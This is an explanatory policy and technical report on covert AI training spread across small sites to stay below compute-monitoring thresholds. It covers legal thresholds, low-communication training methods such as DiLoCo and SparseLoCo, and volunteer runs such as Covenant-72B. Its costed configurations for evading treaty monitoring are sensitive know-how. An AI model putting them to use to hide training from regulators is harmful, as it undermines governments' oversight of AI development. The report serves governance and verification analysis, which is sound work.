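# Covert AI training spread across many small sites below monitoring thresholds

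## Why AI agreements rely on thresholds, and how splitting up chips gets around them

Covert dispersed training means training one AI model on chips that a single organiser has spread over many sites, each with too few chips for a regulator to notice. It is a way to evade rules that apply only above a certain quantity of computing. A few laws already contain such rules, and several groups want to write stricter ones into a treaty. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judged that new training methods make this evasion much more feasible than before, though they were unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

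### What it takes to train a large model

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a fragment of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A standard formula for the total FLOP in a run is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formula then implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

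FLOP measures an amount of computation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, reaches at most 990 trillion FLOP/s on numbers stored in 16 bits. Policy proposals use it as a unit, with one H100-equivalent meaning that much capacity from any manufacturer's hardware. At its rated speed, a single H100 would need about 1,200 years to do the arithmetic used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and 10,000 of them would need about six weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

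The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which Kryś and colleagues equate to the supply of around 80,000 households. They cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

Developers have mostly put the chips for a training run in one place because the chips work on the same model at the same time and must keep merging their results, in ordinary training after every step. This requires very fast links. Servers in a modern data centre are connected at 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times the speed of a consumer internet connection. A single site also lets one crew repair everything, but outsiders can find it. Rahman says nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, since grid monitoring and satellite images reveal its power draw and footprint. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that infrared imaging can also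 pick up the waste heat.

Leading AI companies have already begun to train models across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues expect this to become more common because it is hard to get enough power in one location. Splitting a training run among a few giant facilities does little to hide it, so the problem for an agreement begins when the sites are small.

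### Thresholds for runs and thresholds for clusters

These rules are motivated by concern about what a model can do, but they set thresholds on training computation. The main reason is that a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives three more reasons. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. Computation also tracks cost, so it directs regulators to the richest developers. Finally, a third party such as a cloud company could check the figure without seeing proprietary information. Ansari adds a reason that matters more for treaties, which is that chips are physical goods and governments can restrict who gets them.

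Training compute is a loose proxy for a model's ability, and it is getting looser. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models every year. Developers also now get more ability by letting models reason for longer when they answer, which a count of training FLOP can miss. Erben and colleagues still considered training compute the best measure available before a model's release.

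A *training-run threshold* is a total number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, accept regulation of the model, or not carry out the run at all. Four thresholds come up repeatedly. The strictest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence. The European and Californian rows below are current as of May 2026.

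| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities"; the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity | In force; duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million | In force |
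| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | The developer had to report the run and its security and risk practices to the government | Rescinded; in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on the run; runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring | Proposal only |

These thresholds also differ in what happens when a developer crosses them. Crossing the European threshold brings tests and paperwork, which a developer who can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can probably afford too. Crossing the MIRI threshold would be illegal, and it is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation. The stricter the rule, the more a developer gains by hiding, so covert training is mostly a problem for treaties that do not exist yet.

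A *cluster threshold* applies to hardware. It is an amount of chip capacity, counted together, above which the holder must register the chips and perhaps accept monitoring. Executive Order 14110 had one of these as well, for clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s. In the MIRI draft the line is 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, and the draft's term for anything larger is a covered chip cluster. (Where the line ought to lie is a hard question with its own literature.)

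Enforcing the training-run threshold depends on the cluster threshold. A run's FLOP can be calculated with the formula above, using the size of the model and its training text, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilization and running time. Both methods rely on figures from the developer. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on computation figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run. That may be tolerable when a developer reports a run but understates its computation, because an auditor can compare the two methods. When a developer reports nothing, the regulator has no model to measure and no records to audit, so it can only begin to investigate if it knows that the chips exist.

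Sixteen H100s running continuously at their rated 16-bit speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If every larger cluster is monitored, no unregistered cluster can quickly reach the banned level by itself. However, several unregistered clusters could reach it sooner by splitting the work.

### No agreement in force

No international agreement that caps or monitors AI computing is in force as of December 2026. The two governments whose participation would matter most discussed AI at two summits that autumn, but they did not discuss chip registration at either one.

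During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House and the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Before the second summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American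 lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In Shenzhen, Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chips came up mainly as a grievance. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the large unresolved disputes. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. These US trade restrictions don't let either country see what the other does with the chips it has. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

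### Compute structuring

In banking, "structuring" means breaking a large sum of cash into deposits small enough to escape reporting. *Compute structuring* similarly means splitting computing work, or the chips themselves, so that each part stays below a reporting threshold.

Until recently, the need for fast links between chips largely kept developers from evading thresholds by splitting up their chips. Someone could buy a thousand chips and put them in sixty buildings, but the buildings could not usefully train one model together. Low-communication training methods, the best known of which is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023), have weakened that obstacle. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally exchanges a compressed update with the others. Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods change how developers can arrange their chips but do not reduce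 the total computation or the number of chips needed.

Compute structuring can happen in two settings. In the first, the cheater rents chips, dividing a training run into smaller workloads and placing them in parallel with several cloud providers, perhaps under several names. The chips are not secret, since each provider knows its own hardware, bills for it, and can see roughly how hard a customer is using it. But nobody knows the total, because each provider's records cover only its own customers. A run split four ways looks to each provider like one mid-sized client. The remedy is for providers to know who their customers are and to share information.

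In the second setting, the cheater owns the chips and keeps them at many small undeclared sites, so there is no provider and there are no billing records. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, studied this case against the institute's own draft treaty. Rahman assumed a well-resourced developer, sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, a two-year limit on the run, and an authority that is actively searching. Rahman concluded that sites this small would escape detection by heat or power draw, leaving the authority with network monitoring and physical observation. Finding a site might not be enough, because a room with sixteen chips is legal under the draft and the authority would still have to prove that the room was part of something larger.

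### Open volunteer training

Covert dispersed training is easy to confuse with public projects that use the same techniques. Several start-ups, such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research, train models over the internet on chips contributed by volunteers and partners around the world. Kryś and colleagues estimated that such companies had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Their best-known early result was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained on chips on several continents.

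Kryś and colleagues proposed using "distributed" for training at distant sites under one coordinating body, which this report calls "dispersed", and "decentralised" for training on community chips with no central coordinator. Decentralised training in this sense is still partly an aspiration, since as of 2025 no project had removed every central point of control.

Open and covert training runs cause opposite problems for an agreement. An open project has to advertise for contributors, so authorities will know about it, but if it is fully decentralised, nobody can be held responsible for it and nobody can shut it down. A covert dispersed run is hard to detect, but it has an organiser whom a court or treaty body could hold to account, and a plan that someone could expose. Open projects also publish their methods and results, which show what a secret organiser could copy.

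### Three possible cheaters

Ansari divides adversaries into commercial actors, non-state groups and governments. The same division works for dispersed training, since the three differ in how much money they have and who is trying to catch them.

A company has the skills and often the budget for covert training, but its employees, suppliers and accountants could expose it. Its government, if it has signed the agreement in good faith, can also search premises and compel testimony. The company presumably wants to earn money from the model too, which is hard to do if it cannot explain where the model came from.

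A non-state group may care less about selling anything and has fewer people who could talk, but it is limited by money. In Rahman's simulation, a dispersed run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware. A modest organisation could afford the first, but almost no one except a very large company or a state could afford the second.

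A government hiding its own project is the hardest case. Most of the tools that work against a company are domestic, such as the police, the grid operator's data, cloud providers' records and the courts that would protect a whistleblower, and here the cheating government controls them. A state also has less need to scatter its chips, because it can try to build one large secret facility instead. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought such a facility probably did not exist yet, but that this could change as governments came to see what was at stake. They also expected Beijing and Washington each to assume from the first day that the other was hiding chips. Their draft therefore lets each country run its own verification, using satellites, signals intelligence and other means that do not depend on the other side's cooperation.

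## How separate sites can train one model over slow connections

### Why the usual method fails over the internet

A dispersed run has to train one model on chips that sit in different places and communicate slowly. The usual way to share training among many chips is *data parallelism*. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes a different batch of text. From that batch it computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed slightly. At each step the replicas average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so they stay identical.

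The gradient is hard to send because it contains one number for every parameter in the model. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, uses DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 steps of 63 million tokens each. If the replicas were at separate sites, each site would have to upload its gradient and download the average at every step, a total of 43 trillion bits at 32 bits per number. Over a connection of 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a typical home upload speed, one exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Each exchange would take under ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

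An organiser can reduce this traffic by having the sites exchange data less often or send less each time. The methods that work over ordinary internet connections do both.

### DiLoCo: exchanging every few hundred steps

Replicas can exchange data less often by using *local SGD* (stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure of following gradients from small batches), in which each replica takes many steps alone before they average their parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of periodic averaging to work from 2010. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to language models. One round of DiLoCo works as follows.

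1. All k sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Site i takes H training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others, and ends with its own parameters, θᵢ.
3. The site computes its update, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average their updates: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An *outer optimiser* uses Δ to change θ, and all sites begin the next round from the result.

Within step 2, each site uses AdamW, the most common rule for turning a language model's gradients into parameter changes. The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies a different rule:

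m ← β·m + Δ

θ ← θ − α·(Δ + β·m)

Here α sets the size of the change, and m is the momentum, a running total of past updates in which older ones count for less (β is between 0 and 1). With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule simply averages the sites' parameters. Momentum improves on plain averaging because changes that recur from round to round build up. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that a model with 512 million parameters had a loss, a measure of prediction error, of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it.

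An update contains one number per parameter no matter how many steps went into it, so communication falls in proportion to the number of exchanges. A run of 100,000 steps needs 100,000 exchanges under data parallelism but only 200 under DiLoCo with H = 500, a reduction by a factor of H. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a step takes 4 seconds to compute and an exchange takes 60. With an exchange after every step, the chips compute for only 6.25% of the time. Exchanging every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, raises that to over 97%.

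H cannot grow without limit, because replicas drift apart as they train separately, and averaging very different replicas may produce a poor model. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 400 million parameters, the drift was mild. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication twentyfold and increased perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 2.9%. Douillard and colleagues also gave the sites different kinds of text and found that the final model was about as good as when every site had a random mixture. It is harder to establish how much drift would harm larger runs with more sites.

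### Computing while the update travels

In the original DiLoCo, the chips wait during each exchange. The connection sits unused for most of the round and then has to carry a whole model's worth of numbers at once. According to Epoch AI, sites in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging, so the chips were idle for nearly a sixth of the time.

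Douillard, Donchev and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and had the sites exchange the fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains locally for 100 steps between exchanges, and total traffic stays the same but is spread more evenly. In a 24-layer model, this cut the peak load eightfold.

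They also let the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives a few steps later, each site applies the outer optimiser to the fragment's old starting point and blends the result with the version it has trained in the meantime. The average is slightly out of date by then, which in their tests raised the loss by less than 0.2% for delays of up to ten steps. They recommend no more than five, since longer delays save little extra time.

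One paper estimated that training a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens with data parallelism would take 109 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second. The paper's method would take 53 minutes over the same link, compared with 40 minutes over an infinitely fast one. It also sent 1.1 terabytes in total, compared with 441 for data parallelism. Part of that reduction came from using 4 bits for each number in an update.

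### Sending a small part of the update

Sites can send less data by using fewer bits per number, which is called quantisation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model with two billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 increased the loss by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits increased it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%. Quantisation alone can therefore safely shrink the data about eightfold, from 32 bits per number to 4.

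A bigger saving comes from sparsification, which means sending only the largest numbers in the update and leaving out the rest. If a site simply discards the rest, the model learns noticeably worse. *Error feedback* avoids much of this loss. The site keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to its next update, so that small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. If eᵢ is the stored remainder and sᵢ the message that site i sends, each round works like this:

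sᵢ = compress(β·eᵢ + Δᵢ)

eᵢ ← β·eᵢ + Δᵢ − sᵢ

θ ← θ − α·(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

These equations have no momentum term. Sarfi and colleagues found that sparsification worked badly in DiLoCo, with or without error feedback, while the outer momentum remained. When they removed the momentum, sparsification with error feedback gave better models than DiLoCo's full-size updates. They called this method SparseLoCo. They attribute the result to the stored remainder, which already has the effect of momentum. When a site sends only a few numbers, the rule for eᵢ is almost the same as the rule for m, since both keep a fading total of past updates. On their 512-million-parameter model, each SparseLoCo replica sent 17 megabytes at each of 163 exchanges, whereas data parallelism sent 1.02 gigabytes at each of 2,445. SparseLoCo therefore sent roughly 900 times less data for almost the same loss (2.70 against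 2.69).

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. They cut each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096). A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 bits needed to send all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each. Positions take up most of the message. In theory about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would raise the compression factor to nearly 220, but Lidin and colleagues found that encoding the positions so tightly took too long.

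### Sites that are late or drop out

DiLoCo's averaging step relies on every site delivering its update on time, so one slow site makes the others wait. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that the usual averaging procedure, in which machines pass partial sums around a ring, can fail altogether when a single link breaks.

Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program called the synchroniser holds the shared parameters and needs only ordinary processors, because its arithmetic is simple. Each site trains continuously and replaces a fragment of its parameters whenever the synchroniser sends a new version. Once a minimum number of sites, possibly just one, have sent updates, the synchroniser waits a short grace period for others and then combines what it has received. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since the last exchange,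 and none to sites that are missing. A site that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from another site and rejoins.

Decoupled DiLoCo tested the grace period by training a small model on eight groups of chips from two hardware generations. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, even before random delays were added. Waiting for all eight groups kept the chips usefully busy 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4% on a set of text tests. With a minimum of one group and no grace period, the chips were fully busy but the score dropped to 51.4%. Adding the grace period raised the score to 55.3% with no idle time. The experiment used eight groups of well-run data-centre chips, so it is weaker evidence about a network of a hundred small sites on consumer connections.

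Sites can also do without the synchroniser by using gossip averaging, which Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues applied to DiLoCo. Sites pair up at random, and each pair averages its numbers. One round of pairing removes about half of the disagreement between sites, measured as squared distance from the overall average. If a connection fails, the round continues, but the two sites end up a little further from the others. However, the replicas never agree exactly, so their updates are noisier.

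### A worked example at 100 Mbit/s

In one of Rahman's configurations, each site has 16 Nvidia GH200 chips and a 100 Mbit/s connection, and the sites together train a model with 160 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, the full update is 5,120 gigabits. Compressed by a factor of 150, it is about 34 gigabits, which takes nearly six minutes to send.

Whether six minutes is long depends on how long the site computes between exchanges. Suppose each site processes 393,216 tokens per step, as each participant did in Covenant-72B. By the standard formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one step for a model with 160 billion parameters takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 16 chips are rated at 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. If they achieve 40% of that, as Douillard and colleagues assumed in their simulations of Streaming DiLoCo, a step takes about 30 seconds.

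| Form of the update | Size | Time to send at 100 Mbit/s | Training steps in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 32 bits per number | 5,120 gigabits | 14 hours | about 1,700 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 640 gigabits | 1.8 hours | about 215 |
| Compressed 150 times | 34 gigabits | 5.7 minutes | about 11 |

Rahman's simulator set H to 19 for this configuration, or about nine and a half minutes of computing between exchanges. A site that trains while it sends can finish the upload in that time without delaying training. If it stopped training to send, its chips would be idle for more than a third of the run. With 16-bit arithmetic the chips are half as fast, which would double the time available for the upload.

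A larger model does not change this comparison much, because doubling the parameters doubles both the size of the update and the work in each step. The transfer still lasts about 11 steps. Faster chips make the problem worse because they finish each step sooner, while bigger batches reduce it.

The number of sites is a more serious complication. The table counts one update in one direction, but in Covenant-72B every participant also downloaded all the other updates chosen for that round. These can't be combined into one equally short update, because each site keeps different positions. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman's cheapest configuration has 34 sites. If each site downloaded the other 33 updates at 100 Mbit/s, it would need about three hours, the time taken by nearly 400 training steps. Rahman's simulator gives H = 19 for both 7 and 34 sites, so the simulated traffic per site evidently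 does not grow with the number of sites. A server could keep that traffic constant by averaging the updates and sending back one newly compressed result, but compressing twice loses more information. Faster downloads would also help; Rahman cites average speeds in the United States of 310 Mbit/s for downloads and 57 Mbit/s for uploads. Even so, an organiser with dozens of sites who copied Covenant-72B's method would need much longer intervals than 19 steps.

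Latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, is a much smaller problem than bandwidth. Rahman assumed a latency of 100 milliseconds, which is large for a connection within one country but makes no practical difference to each 340-second transfer. Sites on different continents can therefore train together almost as easily as sites in neighbouring towns, if their connections have the same bandwidth.

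### Why memory limits the size of the model

In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model. AdamW stores two extra numbers for each parameter, so ordinary training takes three times the space of the parameters alone, or 12 bytes per parameter at 32-bit precision. DiLoCo also stores the parameters from the start of the round and the outer momentum, which brings the total to five times. Douillard and colleagues showed that a site can keep most of this extra data in ordinary computer memory and move it onto the chips one fragment at a time. For a 100-billion-parameter model, that reduces the additional chip memory to about 2%.

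The first three copies are harder to move, because the chips use them at every step. For 160 billion parameters they take up 1,920 gigabytes, and Rahman's 16 GH200 chips have 2,304 gigabytes in total. Intermediate results also need space, so this model is close to the limit. Sixteen H100s have the same rated speed but only 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and in the simulator they get a model of 91 billion parameters. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 4,900 gigabytes. Adding sites does not raise this limit, because each site needs its own full copy. The organiser can use the extra computation to train the small model for longer, but with diminishing returns.

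### Splitting one model across several sites

To train a larger model, a group of sites can share one replica. In *pipeline parallelism*, each site holds some of the model's layers. The first site runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the next site, and so on to the last. The gradients then pass back through the sites in reverse order. This happens at every training step, so it needs far more communication than DiLoCo.

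Each layer of Covenant-72B produces 8,192 numbers per token. If two sites split such a model and sent those numbers at 16 bits each, a batch of 393,216 tokens would amount to about 52 gigabits in each direction. That is more than the whole compressed update in the worked example, and sending it at 100 Mbit/s would take almost nine minutes for a step that takes seconds to compute. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research, a start-up, compressed activations up to 100 times and trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. Compression of that order would cut the transfer time in this example to about five seconds.

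Slow connections hinder training less for large models than for small ones. Doubling a layer's width doubles the activations to send for each token but roughly quadruples the computation, a relationship engineers call the square-cube law.

The two methods can be combined. In the largest configurations that Rahman modelled, each pair of sites splits one replica of a 180-billion-parameter model, and the pairs exchange DiLoCo updates. Long chains of sites are unattractive because every boundary between sites adds some compression error to every step.

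### Work that needs little communication

All of this concerns pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Pretraining is the hardest kind of training to spread across sites, because every batch of text changes the parameters and every replica has to incorporate those changes.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to improve reasoning, requires sites to exchange less data. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Separate sites can write the attempts and send back only text and scores, while a single site makes the adjustments. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 30 kilobytes, over 100,000 times less than the compressed update in the worked example. Writing attempts also takes much less memory than training, because the sites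 don't store gradients or AdamW numbers. Kryś and colleagues note that one Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

The writing sites still need new parameters as the model improves. In asynchronous reinforcement learning they may work with a version two to five steps old, so they can download the new one in the background. Over a slow connection, these downloads are the main remaining burden. A full 160-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes about seven hours to download at 100 Mbit/s, so the organiser would have to send compressed changes or let the sites use older versions.

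Estimates differ on how much of the work is writing. Kryś and colleagues say there can be 1,000 forward passes (runs of the model that produce output) for each backward pass (the calculation of gradients). That ratio overstates the imbalance in computation, because the model writes one token per forward pass but learns from a whole attempt at once. Epoch AI compares the computation and finds a smaller imbalance. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning run, the writing sites used about four times as much computing as the sites that adjusted the parameters.

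Generating synthetic data, where an existing model writes text for training another, needs even less communication between sites. The writing model does not change, so each site downloads it once and afterwards only sends text. The MIRI draft agreement bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for pretraining. If a limit like this counted only the computation used to update parameters, and not the computation used to generate text, it would miss about four-fifths of the computation in a run like INTELLECT-2, which is the part an organiser can most easily spread across sites.

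## What has been trained across separate sites so far

By December 2026, several groups had used low-communication methods to train models with up to 100 billion parameters. In some runs, volunteers lent chips and linked them over the public internet. In others, a company or state laboratory linked its own data centres over much faster connections. The volunteer runs more closely resemble a covert run, because their sites are small and their connections fairly ordinary.

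### Pluralis-8B

The most recent volunteer run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the training compute at 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. Pluralis Research had already trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines. The new run used 330 contributors' machines, about 60 of them at any moment. Pluralis used pipeline parallelism, splitting the model into seven slices and giving each slice to several machines, and compressed the activations 100-fold.

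The machines had a combined rated speed of about 40 H100-equivalents. Pluralis ran the first and last slices entirely on its own data-centre machines, which supplied 30% of that speed. It also kept four of its own machines in every middle slice, and only Pluralis machines averaged the replicas' parameters.

Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s, and the median machine had 703 Mbit/s. In earlier tests, exchanges between replicas failed more often at 100 Mbit/s, the speed Rahman's covert scenario assumed, and at 50 Mbit/s, although the system could continue with partial results. Many contributors were probably not home users, since the median machine had 504 GB of RAM, far more than a home computer has.

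Per unit of rated chip speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster training Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. During the network's fastest stable period, its chips did useful arithmetic at 24% of their rated speed.

The model's training loss ended at 2.41, and the curve stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a single cluster. The reference run used the same compression and averaging method, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines and slow links but not any harm from the compression. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 steps, less than half the length of the full run.

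Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. The team worried more about having too many replicas than about losing some. The last slice was the slowest part of the system, so extra machines there would have sped up the whole run. Avraham and colleagues kept it at 16 replicas because they expected a larger number to drift apart and slow learning by more than the extra speed would make up for.

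### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, a volunteer run that Lidin and colleagues published in March 2026, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, some fifteen times the total for Pluralis-8B. In this run, every site held a full copy of the model.

Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200s. The B200 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so the smallest permitted site comes to about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the 16 at which the MIRI draft would require registration. An average of 16.9 sites and a maximum of 20 contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Anyone could join. A blockchain-based system scored the sites' updates and rewarded useful ones, and the sites exchanged updates through a commercial cloud storage service.

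In each round, the sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were training 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues calculate 82% for INTELLECT-1. They put its average exchange at 8.3 minutes, while Epoch AI puts it at 7 minutes.

The 94.5% is a share of time, and the chips ran well below full speed during that time. Each site processed 11.8 million tokens per 20-minute window. By the standard formula, that is 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 23% of the rated 16-bit speed of eight B200s. Meta reached 38–41% on 16,384 H100s when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, according to *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Some of the shortfall may come from giving every site the same window length regardless of its speed. On average, 24.4 sites also submitted an update in each round, but the system used only 16.9 of these updates and discarded the rest, nearly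 a third.

The reported connection speeds are hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. After 146-fold compression, one site's update is still about 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes to upload. Downloading the updates of 19 other sites would take another ten minutes. Seventy seconds would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. If the stated speeds are right and the chips waited for every transfer, the sites would have been training only a little over 60% of the time. The 94.5% figure for Covenant-72B is therefore probably a poor starting point for estimating what a covert run could do on home connections.

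The run also needed supervision. Fewer sites took part than planned, so around step 80,000 the organisers held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. When progress began to stall at about step 110,000, they cut the outer step size α from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

### Quality against models from a single cluster

Lidin and colleagues ran the same seven tests on Covenant-72B, two earlier models trained over the internet and three trained on ordinary clusters. The table shows results for two of the tests. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The FLOP totals come from the standard formula.

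| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | In one cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
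| K2 | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B beat both large single-cluster models, K2 and Llama 2, on MMLU and lost to both on HellaSwag. K2, from the open research project LLM360, is the closest match, with about 15% more computation. The results make a large loss of quality from dispersal unlikely, but they are not enough to measure a small one, because the models learned from different text. Developers have become better at selecting training text since Llama 2 came out in 2023, which could hide some harm from dispersal. Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison is not fully controlled and suspect that differences in data explain most of the gaps.

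The earlier models trained over the internet did worse. INTELLECT-1, which used up to 14 sites with eight H100s each, scored below Llama 2 7B on all seven tests, though it also used about 30% less computation. Epoch AI estimated that its overall ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time with a similar amount of training computation, and concluded that the loss in ability was modest.

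Consilience, from Nous Research, was trained with nearly five times the computation of INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous used a different method, in which sites exchange heavily compressed updates after every step. The method may not be the reason for the low score, because the tested version came from a project still under way and its training text included code and many languages, which these English tests hardly measure.

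### Reinforcement learning on 800 machines

INTELLECT-2 used far more machines than any of the pretraining runs. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems, and trained QwQ-32B, an existing open model with 32 billion parameters, on the results. Epoch AI called it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025.

This is good evidence that one organiser can have a model's attempts generated at hundreds of sites, but not that pretraining would work with hundreds of replicas. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at one site.

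### Runs between large data centres

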